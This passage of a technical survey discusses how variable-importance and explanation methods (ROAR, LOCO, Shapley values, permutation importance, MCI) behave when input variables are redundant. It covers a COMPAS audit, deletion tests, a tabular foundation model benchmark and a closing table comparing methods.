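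A change in rankings after retraining may or may not make an audit unreliable, depending on what the auditor is asking. If one model relies on postcode and its replacement relies on income, both audits may be correct, but the first result doesn't apply to the second model. A lender could also retrain until it got a model that passed, so an auditor should examine the exact version in use and repeat the audit after each retraining.

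A variable's rank is also a poor test of how much a model relies on it. A model can use postcode heavily even when postcode ranks below income. A model that never uses postcode may still treat groups differently through its use of income, and no ranking of the two variables would reveal this.

Sometimes the auditor cannot run the model. Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had COMPAS scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with each person's race, sex, age and number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony. They trained kernel models to predict the COMPAS score and kept those with errors within about 10% of a reference model's.

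| Variables shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some good models did not use race or sex at all, and shuffling both raised the error of any good model by at most 56%. The reference model's score of 1.09 could not have established that limit, because another good model might have relied on race and sex much more. Every good model relied substantially on the other three variables.

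To apply the range to COMPAS, we have to assume that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. Proxies among the measured variables are another problem. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions for minor offences may partly reflect racial differences in arrest rates, so some of the reliance in the second row of the table could be reliance on a proxy for race.

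## Testing and comparing explanation methods when variables are redundant

Nobody knows the true importance of each variable in a real model, so researchers usually test explanations indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove the variables that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. A steep fall counts as evidence for the explanation. But if a copy of a removed variable remains, accuracy may barely change even though the explanation was right.

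### Deletion tests and ROAR

Many deletion tests keep the model fixed and replace the removed values with something neutral, such as the average. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that the altered inputs look nothing like the training data, so accuracy might fall because of this mismatch and not because the inputs have lost information. Their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altured images and measures its accuracy. They tested this with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed and compared the results with removing pixels at random.

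Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, which suggests that many of the pixels were redundant. ROAR (remove and retrain) tests an explanation method by removing the pixels it ranks as most important and then retraining the model. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal on this test.

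A small example shows how redundancy can produce such a result. Suppose the outcome is A + B, where A and B are independent, and A accounts for 60% of the variance and B for 40%. The inputs are B and two copies of A, called A1 and A2, and the trained model returns ½A1 + ½A2 + B. The table gives the share of the variance that can still be explained after some inputs are removed, either by a new model trained on the remaining inputs or by the original model with averages in place of the removed ones.

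| Order of removal | New model, one removed | New model, two removed | Fixed model, one removed | Fixed model, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 100% | 40% | 85% | 40% |
| A1, B, A2 | 100% | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| B, A1, A2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Random | 87% | 53% | 77% | 43% |

Each copy of A predicts the outcome better than B does, so an explanation of which variables carry the most information should rank A1 and A2 first. Under ROAR, this ranking scores worse than random when one variable is removed and best when two are removed. Averaged over both stages, it leaves 70% of the variance explained, the same as random removal. Ranking B first leaves 60%, so it gets a better score.

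Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until a whole redundant group was removed. They tested removing several different fractions of the inputs because they expected a sharp fall to reveal the group. This works if the explanation ranks the group's members together. However, accuracy also stays level and then drops when an explanation mistakenly ranks useless variables first, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two cases.

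Their own artificial data show that the verdict on a ranking can depend on whether the test measures what a fixed model relies on or what a retrained model needs. They tested a ranking that put the 12 variables without signal ahead of the four that carried it. As variables were removed in that order, the fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model's stayed level until those 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But all 16 variables also contained a shared noise term, and a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 to cancel it, so the fixed model did rely on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining four.

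As with LOCO, a retrained model can switch from A1 to A2, even if the original model used only A1. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns the variables that matter for accuracy overall, not for any particular prediction.

The result also depends on how deleted values are replaced. *TempShap* compared rankings by Shapley value and by one-at-a-time removal on three forecasting datasets, with three kinds of model and three training runs of each. When averages replaced the deleted values, the Shapley ranking did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons. That advantage did not hold when the deleted values were estimated from the remaining ones. Such estimates can restore a deleted copy exactly, so they hide redundancy much as retraining does. The Shapley ranking did better in only 16 comparisons when it ignored whether each score was positive or negative,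 so its handling of redundancy does not fully explain its advantage.

In images, ROAR can score an explanation higher simply because it removes neighbouring pixels together. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in one dataset without using a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. The rectangle lowered accuracy more because it also removed neighbouring pixels, which carry much of the same information.

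Blurring the score maps from existing explanation methods cannot add information about the model, yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to remove other biases from ROAR, had the same weakness. A better score on either test is therefore not enough to show that an explanation describes the model more accurately.

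### Keeping the top variables instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace ROAR's surprising results to information that remains after pixels are removed (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*). Some of it remains in redundant variables, and some in pixels with large negative scores, which ROAR removes last even though they can help a new model identify the class. Removing pixels in order of absolute score, largest first, fixes the problem with negative scores but not the one with redundancy.

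They therefore propose keeping the highest-ranked variables, removing the rest, and judging the explanation by how much accuracy remains. In the example above, keeping only A1 explains 60% of the variance and keeping only B explains 40%, so the test now favours A1. But keeping A1 and A2 still explains only 60%, while keeping A1 and B explains 100%. The test therefore favours a short list without duplicates. This suits someone choosing which measurements to buy, but it penalises an explanation that correctly shows that both copies carry the signal.

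Cai and colleagues also suggest adjusting only the network's final layer after altering the images. If the earlier layers don't pass on A2, the final layer cannot start using it when A1 disappears, so the test stays closer to the original model. The final layer can still switch to A2 if the earlier layers pass on both copies. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this method takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining.

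On three small image datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR rated all three gradient methods worse than random. The new tests consistently ranked integrated gradients first. Cai and colleagues treat this ranking as evidence for the new tests because theory suggests that integrated gradients should rank first. That reasoning is partly circular, since such a test is meant to check whether an explanation method works as well as its theory suggests.

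### Predicting the fall in accuracy

Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, keeps the removal test but changes what counts as a reasonable result. If the top variable has a share q of the total SHAP score and the model's accuracy is a, the "expected accuracy interval" after removing it runs from

a(1 − q) to a(1 + q)

In data on diabetes, self-rated general health had the highest importance score, about 19% of the total. The model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.732, so the interval ran from 0.595 to 0.869. When Salih removed the variable and retrained the model, F1 fell only to 0.722. In simulated data with many correlated variables, F1 stayed at 0.790 through the first two removals. A small fall in F1 after a variable is removed therefore does not necessarily discredit the explanation that ranked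 it highly.

The interval cannot confirm the explanation either. It is centred on the current accuracy, so "no change" always falls inside it. If an explanation wrongly gave the highest score to a useless variable, removing that variable would not change the accuracy, and the result would still stay inside the interval. The formula also does not account for correlation, so it can't show whether a copy of the removed variable made up for the loss.

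Removing the last member of a redundant group can produce a result outside the interval. In Salih's data on wine quality, removing alcohol lowered the explained variance only from 0.292 to 0.264. Removing density next lowered it to 0.145, well below the interval's lower limit of 0.183. This pattern suggests that density had been making up for the loss of alcohol. Five of the nine removals in the wine data gave results outside the interval, compared with two of 19 in the diabetes data and none of 18 in the simulation.

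### Watching the ranking change

Other tests examine the ranking of variables. One is the normalized movement rate, which Salih and colleagues introduced in 2022, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods. To calculate it, researchers remove the top variable, retrain the model, explain it again and measure how far the remaining variables have moved in the ranking, then repeat. A rate near 0 means the order barely changes, and a rate near 1 means it changes a lot.

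A high rate can reveal redundancy. Suppose a lasso model in the earlier example uses A1 and B but ignores A2. The correct ranking of its inputs is A1, B, A2. After we remove A1 and retrain, the new model uses A2 more than B, so A2 moves from last place to first. Both rankings are correct, and they differ because the model changed. *Unifying VXAI* interprets a large shift as a sign that the explanation method lacks robustness, but in this example a correct method produces one. Retraining can also reorder variables when none are removed, as the survey of 77 datasets showed.

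A low movement rate doesn't mean a ranking is accurate, because a method that always listed variables alphabetically would get 0, the best possible score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (2024) used the rate to compare SHAP with the paper's own correction for correlation, and the corrected rankings moved less. On the wine data, SHAP ranked alcohol first and the correction ranked density first, but we can't tell from the movement rate which was right. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024) describes the measure more modestly, as a way to choose a stable model rather than to correct the explanation.

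The modified informative position goes further and builds a new ranking. As *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) explains, it records each variable's position after every round of removal and retraining, divided by the number of variables left. A variable hidden by a copy can therefore rise in the ranking once the copy is removed. But the result combines positions from many models, so it no longer describes the original model.

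*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes merging redundant variables and checking whether the explanation stays the same, which directly tests whether duplication changes the scores. The paper also requires that exact copies get interchangeable scores, but a correct explanation of a model that uses only one copy would fail this requirement. It describes permutation importance as combining shared information across redundant variables. But splitting a linear model's weight evenly between two copies halves even their combined score.

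### Comparisons where the truth is known

Researchers can avoid these indirect tests by creating the data themselves. In its forecasting experiment with two noisy copies, *TempShap* also varied the correlation between the copies and compared how much of their joint value each method assigned to them over ten runs. At a correlation of 0.98, Shapley values assigned them 104% and one-at-a-time removal 50%. At 0.80, the figures were 109% and 42%. At 0.20, they were 72% and 84%, but the results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. This criterion suits Shapley values because they must add up to the value of all the inputs, and the other inputs were noise.

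Another way to test explanation methods is to add exact copies of variables to real data. Conditional Shapley values split credit equally between exact copies. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) tested this split in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* by giving 20 variables in a malware dataset one copy each. With LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, the originals' combined score fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a drop of 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from an equal split.

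The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. If credit were split equally, losses would grow with the number of copies, but with LightGBM they levelled off between 40% and 50%. With XGBoost, some groups of variables lost more than 80% of their score while others briefly gained. Mohseni and colleagues attribute these patterns to how each program chooses which of several identical variables to split on. They describe the detectors as fixed, but a model has to be trained with the copies before it can split on them. The experiment therefore measures both how training divides the model's reliance among the copies and how Shapley values divide credit.

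### The tabular foundation model study

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It uses the labelled rows of a new table as context to predict the unlabelled ones, without adjusting its weights. In November 2026, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* tested whether two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, lead to accurate importance scores. It compared them with three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net.

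The simulated variables were normally distributed with variance 1. Some came in redundant pairs, where the outcome depended on the average of the two. Others were signals, each paired with a proxy, a correlated variable that did not itself affect the outcome. The rest were irrelevant. The correlation within each pair was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Each set of ten variables had one redundant pair, one signal with its proxy and six irrelevant variables. Each set of 50 had five of each kind of pair and 30 irrelevant variables.

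The outcome was a plain sum of the signals, a sum that counted only positive values, a sum of curved functions, or a sum of products of two signals. Combining these four types of outcome with three correlation levels, two numbers of variables and two training set sizes (200 and 1,000 cases) gave 48 settings, each repeated 50 times. The signal had four times the variance of the noise.

The study used three numerical definitions of true importance. It estimated conditional importance with LOCO, and Shapley importance with SAGE and conditional expectations. The third definition, marginal importance, is how much a variable explains alone. The study estimated it by comparing a model trained only on that variable with a constant prediction.

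A fourth definition simply records whether the best prediction needs the variable. For the plain sum at a correlation of 0.9, the study's formulas give these true values:

| Variable | Needed? | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of a redundant pair | Yes | 0.903 | 0.048 | 0.475 |
| Signal with a proxy | Yes | 1 | 0.190 | 0.595 |
| Its proxy | No | 0.810 | 0 | 0.405 |

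A score of 0.8 for the proxy would be a nearly perfect estimate of its marginal importance but a very poor estimate of its conditional importance.

The researchers checked whether each method found the variables with positive importance, ranked them correctly and got their relative importance right. The next table gives the average rank correlation with the true importance for the curved functions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Shapley row covers only the settings with ten variables, because SAGE was too slow with 50.

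| True importance | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Conditional | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 | −0.04 |

The foundation models had their clearest advantage on marginal importance. They found the right variables more often than any boosted-tree program in all three settings where that importance was not zero. When the outcome was a sum of products, no variable explained anything alone, so every marginal score should have been zero. The absolute values of the scores added up to 0.07 times the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3, 0.32 times for TabICLv2, and 1.7 to 6.5 times for the boosted trees.

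Part of this gap may come from overfitting, because the researchers tuned the boosted trees on all the variables and reused those settings when training on one variable.

For conditional importance, the foundation models ranked variables better than the boosted trees and estimated their relative importance more accurately, but were no better overall at finding the right variables. In one difficult setting, with products, 50 variables, 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9, they identified 67% and 57% of the variables with positive conditional importance, while the boosted trees averaged 75%. For Shapley importance, the foundation models and boosted trees were about equal. The elastic net did well on the plain sum and the positive-values sum, but poorly when the outcome involved curves or products.

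Redundancy also limits how high the rank correlations can go. Both members of a redundant pair have the same true importance, but their estimates almost never tie, so for the plain sum, even an otherwise perfect conditional ranking would have an average rank correlation of about 0.93. The foundation models reached 0.92 and 0.93, so they had almost no room to improve. The study's main tables average over the three correlations, so they do not show how much redundancy alone reduced accuracy.

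### Why a comparison needs a stated target

Even when we know how the data were generated, the correct importance scores depend on how importance is defined. In the earlier example, A1, A2 and B have marginal values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, conditional values of 0, 0 and 0.4, and Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. MCI would match the marginal values perfectly, LOCO the conditional values and SPVIM the Shapley values, and each would fail when tested against either of the other two lists.

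Published comparisons reach opposite conclusions because they define correct importance differently. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* defines true importance so that it falls for two variables as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, and counts ordinary permutation importance as wrong when it does not also fall. *Disentangled Feature Importance* treats a similar fall in LOCO scores as underestimation. *Local MDI+* (2025) tests whether a method ranks the variables that generate the outcome above others correlated with them. Its own method was the only one to do so at extreme correlations, but a scientist looking for every variable that carries the signal would not want near-copies ranked lower.

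Anyone who uses Shapley values in a comparison has to specify whether they are interventional or conditional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two can differ by an arbitrary factor when variables are perfectly correlated.

The table below compares the main families of methods on two exact copies, X1 and X2, which have variance 1 and always equal the outcome. The total to explain is 1, except for permutation importance, which doubles it to 2. Integrated gradients and LIME explain a single prediction, where both copies equal 1 and the baseline is 0. For impurity importance, "averages the copies" means that half the trees split on X1 and the other half on X2.

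| Method | Scores if the model averages the copies | Scores if the model uses only X1 | Do scores sum to the total? | Retraining needed? | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | ½ and ½ | 2 and 0 | Not in general | No | How much worse does this model get if one variable is shuffled? |
| Group permutation importance | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair | Yes, but undivided | No | How much does this model rely on the shared signal? |
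| Impurity importance | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Which splits helped the trees to predict? |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Which inputs moved this output away from the baseline? |
| LIME | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 | Not in general | No | Which inputs affect this output when several are hidden at random? |
| Shapley values, independent draws | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Which inputs does this model respond to? |
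| Shapley values, conditional | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | Yes | No, but needs conditional distributions | Which variables carry information about this model's output? |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | No | No, but needs conditional distributions | What does this variable add to all the others? |
| LOCO | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | No | Yes | Can one drop this variable and keep the rest? |
| SPVIM | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | Yes | Yes | How should variables share credit for predicting the outcome? |
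| MCI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | No | Yes | What is the most this variable can add to any set of the others? |
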